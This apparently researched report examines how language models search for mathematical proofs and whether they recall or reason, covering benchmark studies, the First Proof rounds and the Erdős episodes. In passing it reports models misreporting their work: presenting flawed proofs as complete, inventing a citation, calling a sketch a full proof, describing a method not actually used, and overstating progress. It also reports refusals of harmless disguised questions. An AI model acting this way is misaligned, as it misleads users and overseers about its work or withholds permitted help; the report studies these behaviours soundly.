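Some of this improvement may have come from a term of practice on unfamiliar problems rather than from Schoenfeld's questions. Still, the students learned within a few months to abandon bad approaches much more often, so at least the basic form of this skill does not require rare talent. Research mathematicians make much harder decisions of this kind, sometimes after months of work, and twenty-minute problems can't measure how well they do it.

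### Do experts also just recombine known methods?

Defenders of language models can reasonably reply that if experts mostly recognise familiar patterns and apply methods they remember, it is unfair to criticise a model for doing the same. Schoenfeld writes that much of what looks like strategy is well-organised knowledge of what to do in familiar situations.

Gowers's own work also supports the reply. In *What library reasoning is acceptable in a motivated proof?* (2022), he asks how anyone would think of using the Baire category theorem. Roughly, the theorem is that if each condition on a list, possibly an infinite one, holds for almost every point (in a technical sense of "almost every"), then some point satisfies all the conditions at once. An experienced mathematician who needs such a point, but can only find a different point for each condition, will remember that it may help to show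 that each condition holds for almost every point, and will then think of the theorem. Gowers says that people who don't know this rule are normally quite bad at spotting when the theorem applies. In this case at least, apparent insight comes from remembering when to use a method.

Some of the most surprising human proofs also build on recent work by others. The cap-set problem asks how many points you can choose from an n-dimensional grid, with three positions in each direction, without having three in a line (where lines may wrap around the edges). Jordan Ellenberg and Dion Gijswijt made a breakthrough on it in 2016 by using polynomials in a way that amazed many mathematicians, including Gowers. Gowers points out that the idea came from an earlier paper by Croot, Lev and Pach, who had used it to prove a closely related theorem. Their paper introduced the key lemma with almost no explanation.

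The mathematician David Bessis describes a different kind of contribution in *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026). He says one of his best theorems was "shockingly easy to prove" once he had the right definitions. The hard part was sensing that a theorem of roughly that kind should exist and finding a framework in which to state it. One of his definitions later helped him solve a well-known problem in his field. Yet he says he could get most of the groundwork for the theorem by going through a dozen or so classical papers and replacing their axioms with slightly more general ones. This groundwork also sounds like recombination, although somebody had to see that it was worth doing.

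Experts use known methods all the time, so using them does not distinguish models from experts. The reply therefore refutes the simplest version of the critique, but it does not show that models choose between methods as well as experts do. Schoenfeld warns against making too much of stored patterns, because both chess players and mathematicians have to think strategically when they reach the limits of what they know. Open problems are usually beyond those limits.

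The critics can still argue that experts are better at knowing when to give up on an approach. This depends partly on judging what is likely to be true. Gowers (2023), in *What makes mathematicians believe unproved mathematical statements?*, argues that mathematicians adjust their confidence in a roughly Bayesian way, by comparing how likely each piece of evidence would be if the statement were true with how likely it would be if the statement were false. If a mathematician thinks a conjecture has a 50% chance of being true, and it passes a test that it would certainly pass if true but only half the time if false, their confidence should rise to about 67%. Mathematicians also assume that a surprising statement won't be true unless there is a reason for it, so they may look for a counterexample if they can't imagine a reason.

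Experts also learn from failed attempts. Gowers describes a method he calls successive approximation, in which you try an object that you don't expect to work, find out what is wrong with it, and choose the next one to avoid that fault. A single failure can rule out a huge number of options. If a mathematician is looking for a group (a set with an operation that behaves a bit like multiplication) and realises that no group where the order of multiplication doesn't matter can have the required property, they never need to try another group of that kind. The consecutive composites were a smaller example, since the failure at x+1 showed that the list had to change and that trying other values of x was pointless.

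Gowers thinks that people learn this mostly by doing research, because published papers rarely show it. Machines could still learn it, since reinforcement learning also works by trial and error. Gowers's view does mean that the critics need evidence about how models respond to failure, and can't rely on the models' methods being familiar.

### How far to trust mathematicians' own accounts

Much of the evidence about how experts find proofs comes from their own accounts of their thinking, which are not very reliable. Gowers compares the origin of an idea to a dream, because it can be hard to recall even a few seconds later. This is one reason he did not just invite people to write down how they had found their proofs. Another is that an idea may seem obvious to one person and mysterious to someone else.

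Mathematicians may not notice the mental work they do. Bessis repeats a remark by the influential mathematician Jean-Pierre Serre that writing a revolutionary 100-page paper had required no thinking. Presumably Serre had done a great deal of thinking beforehand, or did it without being aware of it. Bessis also thinks the profession discourages people from talking seriously about intuition, so the existing accounts may not be typical.

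A motivated proof shows how somebody could have found an idea, not how anyone did, so it doesn't solve this problem. Gowers says that he has sometimes had to think very hard about a puzzling proof before he could come up with a plausible story about its discovery. Someone can also write a story that only sounds plausible. When Frieder and colleagues asked two language models in 2024 for motivated proofs of five results, the models often gave an empty justification for the step that needed explaining. For Cantor's theorem, OpenAI's o1-preview wrote, without explanation, that an "important question" was whether x belonged to f(x), which is the idea it was supposed to explain. A person who already knows the answer could easily do the same.

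Recordings of people at work, like Schoenfeld's, are better evidence because they capture false starts that people might later forget or leave out. Gowers has made videos of himself solving competition problems while thinking aloud. Frieder and colleagues suggest following whole research projects from beginning to end, but acknowledge that this would be hard to do on a large scale without creating a lot of extra work for the mathematicians.

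## Why might language models search for proofs differently from people?

Gowers has suggested reasons why a language model might explore more dead ends than a mathematician would. It may have learned from proofs that leave out the failed attempts, it may work fast enough that poor choices do little harm, or its training may never have discouraged wasted effort. He also thinks that good judgement may emerge as models grow, and that the difference may matter only for a small class of problems. These explanations lead to different predictions. Since 2025 researchers have measured how reasoning models search, though mostly on puzzles and competition questions rather than research problems.

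### What pruning is worth

Suppose a searcher keeps b options at each step and can try N complete paths. The search reaches depth d, where bᵈ = N, so d = log N / log b. A careful searcher who keeps 2 options per step and tries about 1,000 paths reaches depth 10, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. A fast searcher who keeps 10 options per step reaches only depth 9 after trying a billion paths, about a million times as many.

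With 10 options at each step, making the fast searcher ten times faster lets it search only one step deeper. If it keeps 3 options at each step, the same billion paths reach a depth of 18 steps. Reaching that depth with 10 options would take a billion billion paths.

This calculation leaves out the risk that a searcher will prune the option that leads to the proof. If the careful searcher keeps the right option 90% of the time at each step, they keep the whole path through all ten steps only about 35% of the time. A searcher who prunes less may therefore find proofs that more selective people keep missing.

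A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and a few tokens usually get nearly all of the total. This ranking in effect prunes the tree of possible proofs, so the model never searches the whole tree. The dispute is therefore about how many options a model effectively keeps at each step.

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured a version of this number for tokens, called the branching factor, which is the exponential of the average entropy (a measure of uncertainty). A model that always chose evenly between eight tokens would have a branching factor of 8. If it always chose between two tokens with probabilities of 90% and 10%, the branching factor would be about 1.4, because it would rarely choose the second. In Meta's Llama models, training to follow instructions cut the branching factor by a factor of two to five overall, and in some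 cases from 12 to 1.2 at the start of the output. The branching factor also usually fell as the text went on.

A branching factor of 1.2 means that a model has few likely options for each token, but a token is much smaller than a step in a proof. Over 50 tokens, this still allows the equivalent of about 9,100 different continuations, and most of them could be different wordings of one mathematical idea. Yang and colleagues also used tasks such as exam questions, news and stories. To compare models with mathematicians, researchers would have to count the mathematically different options at each step, which is much harder.

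### Proofs that hide the search

In 2025 Gowers attributed the difference to the training data. A model that learns to predict published proofs also learns to introduce objects without showing where they came from. When he gave models statements that were too hard for them, they often introduced an unexplained object and gave a wrong argument for it. Such an argument looks a lot like a correct one, especially if it skips details, so training on text alone does little to discourage it.

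If this were the main cause, we would expect models that are stuck to present faulty proofs as complete instead of reporting that they found none. We would also expect them to search better after training on accounts of how people found proofs. But developers no longer train models on text alone. They also use reinforcement learning, which lets a model learn from its own failed attempts, much as mathematicians learn by doing research.

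Reinforcement learning therefore weakens this explanation considerably, but it does not show that a model can use a failed idea while still working on the problem, as a mathematician does when one failure rules out a whole class of objects. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*. They used a language model to turn reasoning models' written working into graphs and mark the abandoned branches. When they edited the failed branches out of attempts that had ended in wrong answers, accuracy rose substantially.

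The failed branches apparently kept influencing the models after they backtracked. Experts often learn from a failed attempt, but here the failed attempts seem to have hurt the models more than they helped. The experiment used problems with known answers and models from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may handle their failures better.

### Speed and knowledge in place of judgement

By August 2026 Gowers was putting more weight on speed and knowledge. People can try relatively few ideas, so they have to choose carefully. A model can try far more ideas and draw on far more standard arguments, so it can succeed without learning to rule out most ideas early. He thought it possible that models were succeeding with methods that would be extremely inefficient for a person, and that they had not yet been given problems hard enough to expose the weakness.

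Some earlier findings are consistent with a search that relies on speed. *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*, a 2025 study by the research group Epoch AI, describes xAI's model as state of the art at "grinding out" solutions to medium-hard competition problems, and reports that professional mathematicians thought it might be the best available for searching the literature. Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, argued that reasoning models wander through possible solutions instead of exploring them systematically. They found that models could look competent on simple tasks but got much worse as complexity increased. A searcher that relied on speed would show this pattern, but so would almost any solver.

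A system that relies on repeated attempts should gain a lot from extra attempts on moderately hard problems and almost nothing on very hard ones. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one solution. If the chance is one in a million, all 100 attempts will almost certainly fail.

Results on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of expert-level problems, showed signs of such a limit in October 2025. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, models had solved 57% of the problems at least once, but less than 70% were within those models' reach. On that estimate, running the same models repeatedly would have added less than 13 percentage points. Much of the progress since then must have come from better models.

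The evidence on whether longer working helps is mixed. DeepSeek's R1-Zero wrote longer attempts as it became more accurate. Feng and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which researchers improved results by adding the word "wait" when a model was about to stop. In later studies, adding it repeatedly eventually made results worse. When Feng and colleagues compared attempts at the same question, the longer ones were generally less accurate. These findings are compatible, because a hard problem may need a lot of working, but an attempt can also be long because it went wrong several times.

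The main objection to Gowers's explanation is that speed costs money, so developers have reason to want an efficient search. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, reports OpenAI's claim that each of its ten August results cost less than $2,000 at an existing model's token prices. This makes it less likely that the search on those problems was hugely wasteful. But Willison notes that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. If there were many, the company was in effect guessing and checking which problems its model could solve.

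### Rewards that ignore dead ends

R1-Zero's reward didn't depend on how the model reached an answer, so an attempt that went straight to the right answer scored the same as one that explored five dead ends first. If training doesn't penalise dead ends, we might expect models to explore many of them and to abandon good approaches carelessly.

*Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) reports that two openly available models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview, often dropped promising approaches too early on challenging mathematics problems, which it calls "underthinking". The models changed approach more often on harder problems and in attempts that ended in wrong answers. *SmartSwitch* (2025) describes the same two patterns. Schoenfeld's students usually had the opposite problem of sticking with their first idea.

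Models may switch approaches more often because a question is hard, in which case the switching may not be what causes their errors. To control for difficulty, Feng and colleagues had ten reasoning models attempt each question 16 times and compared only attempts at the same question. In every model, attempts with a larger share of their steps in abandoned branches were less likely to be right. This share predicted errors more consistently than the length of the working or the amount of checking.

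The pattern also appears outside mathematics. In *AbductionBench* (2026), a test of finding the best explanation for a set of observations, eight models backtracked more around the middle of attempts that ended in wrong answers. But those attempts already contained more unresolved contradictions in their first steps, so the problems had often started before the backtracking. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that a small model working on competition mathematics also tended to make its errors early, and that the later steps followed sensibly from them. The model could sometimes recover if it tried again from the same intermediate point, which may be one reason why extra attempts help.

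Feng and colleagues' results also suggest an objection to this explanation, which is that training does discourage dead ends, though only weakly and indirectly. If attempts with fewer failed branches are right more often, rewarding right answers already favours them. A limit on length also favours them, because an attempt that spends too long on dead ends reaches the limit before it finishes.

Gowers proposed reducing a model's reward during training if it explored too many dead ends or "cheated" by taking the answer from the literature. He thought this might lead the model to do research in a more human way and get better results on the kinds of problems where models had not yet had much impact.

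In *SteadyThought*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026) found the points where a model changed approach, then kept it on the old approach by making words such as "wait" and "however" almost impossible for it to write. If it then reached the right answer, they trained it to prefer carrying on over switching. They trained four open models this way, the largest with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). On average, the models' working became 19% to 35% shorter and their accuracy rose by about 2 to 4 percentage points. The models also became more accurate at programming, even though all the training problems were mathematical.

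So at least some of the switching was wasteful, and training can reduce it. The experiment did not test Gowers's more ambitious hope, because the mathematics tests used school and competition problems with known answers. It also rewarded persistence in good approaches and did not penalise dead ends themselves.

Penalising a model for using words such as "alternatively", which some earlier methods treat as signs of switching approaches too early, could easily backfire. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ARBOR*, reconstructed the search trees of a model with 8 billion parameters on logic puzzles, arithmetic games and planning tasks, where a program can work out whether a branch could still lead to a solution. Half of the steps those methods flagged were leaving branches that could no longer succeed, so the penalty would discourage sensible backtracking as often as it discouraged giving up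 too early.

When the model abandoned a good branch, it typically wasted about a fifth of its tokens, but its chance of getting the right answer hardly changed. The odds of a wrong answer were almost three times as high when an attempt contained an invalid deduction, and the model caught fewer than a third of these errors. For small models on puzzles, invalid deductions therefore seem to cause more wrong answers than abandoning good branches does. On a research problem, where the search tree is far larger, the wasted time could matter much more.

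Developers could instead reward good intermediate steps, but they would need a reliable way to recognise them. When Li and colleagues used an existing step-grading model to find bad deductions in puzzles, human reviewers agreed with only 9% of its flags. The model was built to grade mathematics, which may partly explain the low agreement. Li and colleagues do not apply their own method to mathematical proofs because it is not clear how to define a branch that could still succeed.

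This is also a serious problem for Gowers's proposal. To penalise dead ends in research, a grader would have to identify which approaches were hopeless, which is the judgement the training is supposed to develop. It would also have to avoid penalising useful failures, such as the deliberate ones in successive approximation.

### Judgement that emerges with scale

Developers may not need a new reward, because a "nose" for progress could emerge from the way they already train models. In that case, newer models should solve harder problems with the same amount of computation and suggest fewer approaches that fail. In August 2026 Gowers didn't think models had developed this ability yet. ChatGPT 5.6 Pro often gave him ideas that sounded promising until he thought about them carefully. He was also encouraged at first by its claims to have reduced his question to a much narrower one, but not after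 five such claims had led to no obvious progress.

Some kinds of search do seem to emerge without a special reward. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studied a model that reasons by repeating an internal computation instead of writing out its working. On multiple-choice questions, the model first gave the options roughly equal probability, then favoured one, and sometimes switched to another. It settled quickly on easy questions, took longer on harder ones, and stayed uncertain when none of the options was right. When it backtracked, it usually dropped an answer close in meaning to the right one. Choosing among four options is very different from finding a proof, but the study shows that a model can search without leaving any trace in its written text. Researchers who only count words such as "wait" could miss this.

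Gowers's doubt about emergence comes from his point about speed. If a broad search keeps working, training puts little pressure on a model to improve its judgement. But the branching calculation suggests that a broad search will almost never succeed on harder problems. As developers train models on those problems, most of the attempts that earn a reward will be those in which the model chose well. At first, though, there may be hardly any successful attempts to learn from.

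One way to check whether newer models have better judgement is to give them the same budget as older ones. In September 2026 Epoch AI released FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 significant Erdős problems that were open in August. AI systems have to prove or disprove them in Lean within a fixed budget. If newer models solve more of the problems, they are probably making better choices, though they could also know more mathematics.

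Examining the working directly would be better, but outsiders rarely see all of it for the strongest models. When OpenAI (2026) announced its disproof of the unit distance conjecture, it said that the model was general-purpose and that nobody had set it up to search through proof strategies. Any pruning of strategies therefore happened within the model's own reasoning. But Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that outside experts saw only an edited version of its train of thought. An edited version can show which idea worked, but it is poor evidence of how many others failed.

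### A difference that matters only in deep searches

Perhaps models and people just have different styles of search, and both work on most problems. The difference would then matter only for problems where the search tree is so deep and branches so much that even a computer has to prune heavily. Gowers thought people might keep an advantage on those problems.

This advantage could be small. In the earlier calculation, both searchers can solve problems up to depth 9, only the careful searcher can solve one at depth 10, and neither can reach depth 11. A community of careful mathematicians might try about a million paths in total, which would give them an advantage at every depth from 10 to 20. But if the fast searcher learned to keep 3 options instead of 10, it would reach depth 18, and people would have an advantage only at depths 19 and 20.

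This explanation is hard to test, because nobody knows how deep a problem is before solving it. The length of the finished proof is a poor guide to depth, since a long proof can consist mostly of routine steps that each have one obvious option.

Depth also depends on how the solver divides up the problem. With 10 options per step, a search for a 20-step proof has 10²⁰ possible paths. If the solver first guesses a lemma that marks the halfway point, it has two ten-step searches, with 2 × 10¹⁰ paths in total. Even if it has to try 1,000 lemmas before finding one that works, the total is 2 × 10¹³ paths, five million times fewer than in the undivided search. A model that guesses and checks may therefore be searching extremely well or badly, depending on how often it guesses a useful lemma.

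## Do models solve problems by recalling solutions they have seen?

If the solution to a problem was in a model's training data, the model doesn't need to work it out. Many early critics suspected that recalling such solutions explained much of what models could do. To test this, researchers have altered old problems, set new ones with unpublished solutions, and looked inside models to see what their answers depend on.

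### Altered problems

GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school word problems that OpenAI published in 2021, became a standard test. In May 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote more than a thousand new problems of the same style and difficulty, called GSM1k, and kept them private. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems. The gap tended to be larger for models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the old problems, which suggests that those models had seen that text in training. The strongest models did about equally well on both sets.

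That October, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates, called GSM-Symbolic, in which a program could change the names and numbers. Scores differed from those on the original problems by up to 15%. Adding a clause that sounded relevant but wasn't lowered scores by up to 65%. In one problem, a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that models matched patterns instead of reasoning logically.

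More recent evidence weakens that conclusion for changes to names and numbers. In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, Kutakh (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, 1,000 pairs of original and altered problems. It solved 97.9% of the originals and 96.6% of the altered versions. In 18 pairs it solved only the original, and in 5 it solved only the altered version. Kutakh did not add irrelevant clauses, so the experiment doesn't show whether models are still misled by them. The templates had also been public for over a year, so the altered problems may have been in the training data too.

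Altering harder problems had a larger effect, at least on the models of 2024 and early 2025. *Putnam-AXIOM* (2025) contains 522 problems from the Putnam competition, including 100 whose constants and variable names can be changed by a program. OpenAI's o1-preview, the strongest model in the study, scored 41.9% on original problems and 19.6 percentage points lower on the variations. The study attributes such drops to "memorized artifacts".

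A model that remembers the method for a problem can still solve it after the numbers change, so Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, also made small edits that stopped the original method from working. They began with 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a widely used set of American high school competition problems. Twelve PhD students wrote two new versions of each problem, both with a different answer from the original. The original method still solved one version but not the other.

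One of the original problems has ten people sitting at a round table. Three of them, chosen at random, will give a presentation, and the task is to find the probability that they sit in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to choose three people and 10 ways to choose three in a row, so the probability is 10/120, or 1/12. In the altered version, the three present in a specific order. The first presenter must sit next to the second, and the second next to the third.

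Order now matters, so there are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 possible outcomes. The second presenter can be any of the ten people, and the other two must be that person's neighbours, in either order. This gives 20 successful outcomes and a probability of 20/720, or 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes correctly inferred that the three must be sitting in a row, but then ignored the order and answered 1/12.

These are the scores of five of the 18 models that Huang and colleagues tested:

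| Model | Original problems | Altered, same method works | Altered, new method needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

### What a drop in score can prove

MetaMath-13B, a small model trained specially for mathematics, had probably memorised the solutions to many problems in the part of MATH released for training models. Some of the 279 problems came from that part, and the rest came from the part reserved for testing. MetaMath solved 32.3% of the original problems from the training part but only 5.2% of those from the test part. On altered versions that needed the same method, it scored 7.3% and 7.8% respectively, so its advantage on the training problems disappeared when the numbers changed.

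By contrast, o1-mini did slightly better on the altered problems than on the originals when the original method still worked. The originals may well have been in its training data, but it could not have solved the altered problems by recalling the original answers, because those were now wrong.

The drop in the last column is harder to interpret because the new versions were meant to need more advanced skills. A person who had never seen the originals would probably do worse on them too. The individual mistakes are better evidence. When Huang and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the altered seating problem 20 times, it got it right half the time, and about 30% of its wrong attempts fell back on the original problem. They also inspected 20 errors by each of two models, and attributed about 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorisation. The samples are small and classifying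 each error took judgement, but the results suggest that even fairly strong models of the time sometimes applied a familiar method without checking that it fitted.

A score can also drop for reasons unrelated to memory. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that simulated typing errors lowered GPT-5.4's score by an average of 14.7 percentage points when it reasoned at length before answering. Typing errors make a question harder to read whether or not a model has seen it before.

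In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) disguised problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination by reversing the words, writing the text in a zigzag or mixing two problems together. They told the models how to undo each change. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost little accuracy, while models with published parameters lost up to 54% on average. Claude Opus 4.6 refused to answer many of the disguised questions, and these refusals lowered its score but are not evidence about its mathematical ability.

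The good results are also ambiguous, because the disguised problems had the same answers as the originals. A model could unscramble a question, recognise it and recall the answer. An altered problem is therefore most informative when it has a different answer but is as difficult as the original. If a model still does well on such problems, it isn't relying on remembered answers, though it may be relying on a remembered method.

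### New competition problems

Competitions supply new problems every year, so a model tested soon after one is unlikely to have seen the solutions. In March 2025, Ivo Petrov, Jasper Dekoninck and colleagues gave leading reasoning models the six problems of the USA Mathematical Olympiad within hours of their release. Experts marked full proofs, whereas earlier tests had mostly checked final answers. Their paper, *Proof or Bluff?*, reported that the first models tested all scored below 5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, added soon afterwards, scored about 25%.

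The proofs contained unjustified assumptions and gaps in logic, and models often inferred a general rule from a few small cases. Some models boxed a final answer when the problem didn't ask for one, probably because training had rewarded boxed answers.

Some of the models' high scores on other competitions probably came from contamination. MathArena, a project that tests models on new competitions, found strong signs of it in the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, on which R1-Zero improved so much. It was natural at the time to attribute all the high scores to contamination, but a model that had learned to find right answers without learning to write proofs would also have failed the olympiad, even if it had never seen a test problem before.

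The results of the International Mathematical Olympiad that July favoured the second explanation. An unreleased reasoning model from OpenAI scored 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal, and Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think got the same score from the competition's official markers. Each model solved five of the six problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. The problems were new, so the models had not seen the answers. The best systems had gone from very poor proofs to excellent ones within four months. Publicly available models were still far behind. The best of them in MathArena's test scored about 31%, below the bronze medal threshold.

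Competition problems are still an imperfect test of reasoning from first principles, because they are written for teenagers with a few hours and a shared stock of techniques. A solver who knows those techniques very well has a large advantage. The easier competitions also soon stopped being useful for comparing the best models. When GPT-5 led its rankings, Epoch AI found that several models scored above 95% at each level from 2 to 5 on its ten-point scale of competition difficulty. GPT-5 scored 69% at level 6, one level below the start of the olympiad problems. By 2026, researchers who wanted hard new problems for testing models were mostly turning to research mathematics.

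### First Proof: ten unpublished research questions

On 5 February 2026, eleven mathematicians published ten questions from their own research, along with encrypted answers. They had already solved each one with a proof of roughly five pages or less, and believed that no proof had appeared online. Most of the questions were lemmas for larger papers. The mathematicians started with about 20 candidates, tried them on Google's and OpenAI's best public models, and rejected any for which a model found an existing answer (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof*). They gave everyone a week to try the remaining ten.

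Experts discussed the proofs online, but the organisers did not grade the submissions or check whether people had helped the models. The organisers' own tests gave each public model one attempt per prompt, and only the answers to questions 9 and 10 were correct.

Both of those questions had close precedents. Joe Kileel set question 9, a variant of a theorem he had published with two colleagues in 2024. The model's proof was different from his, but he thought the earlier paper would have given it a head start. Tamara Kolda set question 10, and the model found a faster method than hers, using an idea she had missed. She then searched online and found the main idea in a 2016 paper.

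Question 1 also had a precedent, a short sketch of the proof that Martin Hairer had posted on his website. One model quoted the sketch and wrongly called it a detailed proof. Others made a false assumption and reached the wrong conclusion. The public models solved two of the three questions for which the organisers had found this kind of material, and none of the other seven. With only ten questions this could be chance, but it is what we would expect if the models relied heavily on existing work.

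Some wrong answers also suggested that the models tended to switch to familiar problems. On question 3, they often replaced the polynomials with simpler ones for which other mathematicians had already solved the problem. On question 2, they sometimes proved an easier, well-known statement instead. Claude had made the same kind of mistake with the round table.

The companies' unreleased systems did better. OpenAI says in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that its proofs for questions 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10 were probably correct, and withdraws an earlier claim about question 2. Howlett (2026) reports in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that Google DeepMind's Aletheia seemed to solve six questions, though experts disagreed about one. Together, the two companies' systems at least partly solved as many as eight, compared with three for all the public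 efforts.

Those extra solutions are fairly strong evidence against recall, because they went well beyond the questions with known precedents. They are weaker evidence about what a model can do alone, because OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy, asked it to expand proofs after experts had commented on them, and chose the best of several attempts. Google said nobody had intervened in its system's work.

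The organisers controlled the second round much more tightly. They ran four systems themselves, allowing 24 hours for ten new problems and no human help (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). One system was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and the other three were harnesses, which are programs that call existing models many times and check their work. Thirty experts refereed the solutions without knowing which system had written them, and at least two read each solution. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor corrections.

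Before the test, the organisers tried the candidate problems on several slightly weaker models. They dropped one problem because a model immediately reduced it to a published result, and another because a model found a paper that quickly led to the answer. The models solved none of the ten remaining problems. This screening made it less likely that a system could pass by finding an existing answer.

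Seven of the ten problems received a passing answer from at least one system. ProofCouncil, a harness built mainly around ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, passed six, and might have passed a seventh if a technical fault had not stopped it from submitting an answer. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro by itself passed five. Running it on all ten problems cost $117, compared with $3,186 for ProofCouncil.

Problem 2 is the clearest case of a remembered or retrieved method. Richard Schwartz had recently proved that a paper Möbius band, a strip joined end to end with a half twist, must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide. For First Proof he asked a similar question about maps that stretch and squeeze the strip, and his theorem did not directly answer it. The three systems that succeeded all adapted his proof. One followed his paper line by line in places and used his labels B, T, D and H, without citing it.

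Schwartz had predicted that a good graduate student who knew his proof could solve the new problem fairly quickly, but that someone who didn't might need years. So although the systems had not recalled an answer, Schwartz had already done most of the hard thinking.

Other problems fit this pattern less well. On problem 5, about a randomly disturbed heat equation, ProofCouncil's solution differed from the human one and proved a somewhat stronger result along the way. It took a classical overall approach and used a known lemma, but applied the lemma differently than the human authors did. All three referees rated the solution essentially flawless. On problem 9, three systems found correct formulas that differed from the human answer and from one another.

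False recall also caused errors. On problem 4, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, and attributed it to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had set the problem. The paper contained no such theorem. A model trained on a lot of mathematics can produce a plausible citation more easily than a missing proof.

In the third round, in October 2026, the best system, an updated ProofCouncil, solved nine of the ten problems. GPT-6 Astra solved seven. Anthropic's system, Siege, solved three and declined to submit answers to five. The organisers scored each solution's correctness from −1 to 1, so a wrong answer could score lower than no answer. A score of at least 0.5 counted as correct (*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, 2026). According to First Proof (2026), GPT-6 Astra cost $36, and each problem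 was solved by at least one system.

| Round | Who judged the answers | Best single system | Solved by at least one system |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Experts in informal online discussion | About 6 of 10 | Up to 8 of 10 |
| June 2026 | 30 referees, without knowing the systems | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| October 2026 | 30 referees, without knowing the systems | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The rounds used different problems and different rules, so the table is only a rough guide to progress. In his 2026 lecture *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao described First Proof as a test on "genuinely novel mathematics". The systems in the second round could read papers online, as could at least three of the five in the third, so a particular solution could have drawn on a source that the problem setters missed. Overlooked sources are very unlikely to explain most of the results, because the experts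 who set the problems had looked for earlier answers.

### Evidence from inside models

Researchers can also ask which training documents an answer depends on. Laura Ruis and colleagues did this in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). They used influence functions, which estimate how the probability of an answer would change if a particular document had counted slightly more in training. They applied the method to 5 million training documents and two models from Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters.

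For factual questions, such as the name of a country's highest mountain, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For simple mathematical questions, the figures were about 7% and zero. The influential documents for these questions tended to show how to do that type of calculation. For example, a piece of code for finding the slope of a line could influence the answers to many questions about slopes.

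The result suggests that the models had learned procedures instead of storing answers, at least on these tasks. But 5 million documents are a small sample of a model's training data, so the sample may have missed influential documents that contained the answers. The finding also supports the claim that models rely on memorised methods, because a procedure learned from many worked examples is a memorised method.

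*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin et al., 2024) found that Llama 3 8B adds numbers by combining many simple rules, rather than by following a single general procedure or recalling stored sums. Each rule responds to a pattern, such as a result falling within a certain range. The paper calls this combination a "bag of heuristics".

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found something similar when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the model roughly estimated the sum, while another worked out that adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of carrying the one, which it had not used.

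This combines stored facts with a procedure that generalises. The numbers from 0 to 99 form 10,000 ordered pairs but only 100 pairs of final digits, so a model that remembers how final digits add can use those facts in thousands of sums it has never seen. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark (2025) reported a more uniform procedure in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. The three models they studied represented numbers partly as positions on circles and added them by a kind of rotation, much as we add hours on a clock face.

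These studies all examined small tasks in models that are now old. They show that "memorised or reasoned" can be a false choice even for two-digit addition, but they can't show how a 2026 model finds a research proof, which may take thousands of written steps.

### The Erdős problems that already had answers

The best-known case of a model getting credit for existing work came in October 2025. Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, announced on social media that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website listing the problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". He had labelled problems as open only to mean that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found papers he had missed, and Weil deleted his post.

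GPT-5 had found the answers by searching the literature rather than recalling them. The search was useful because the solutions were obscure enough that the person keeping the list had overlooked them. The episode made mathematicians much more careful about checking for earlier solutions.

In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro proved Erdős problem 281, and several mathematicians could find no earlier solution. Soon afterwards a contributor to Bloom's site noticed that two old theorems together already settled the problem, which shows that a search can miss an existing solution. The model had probably not copied the old argument, because its proof took a different route. The existence of an earlier solution therefore doesn't prove that a model used it.

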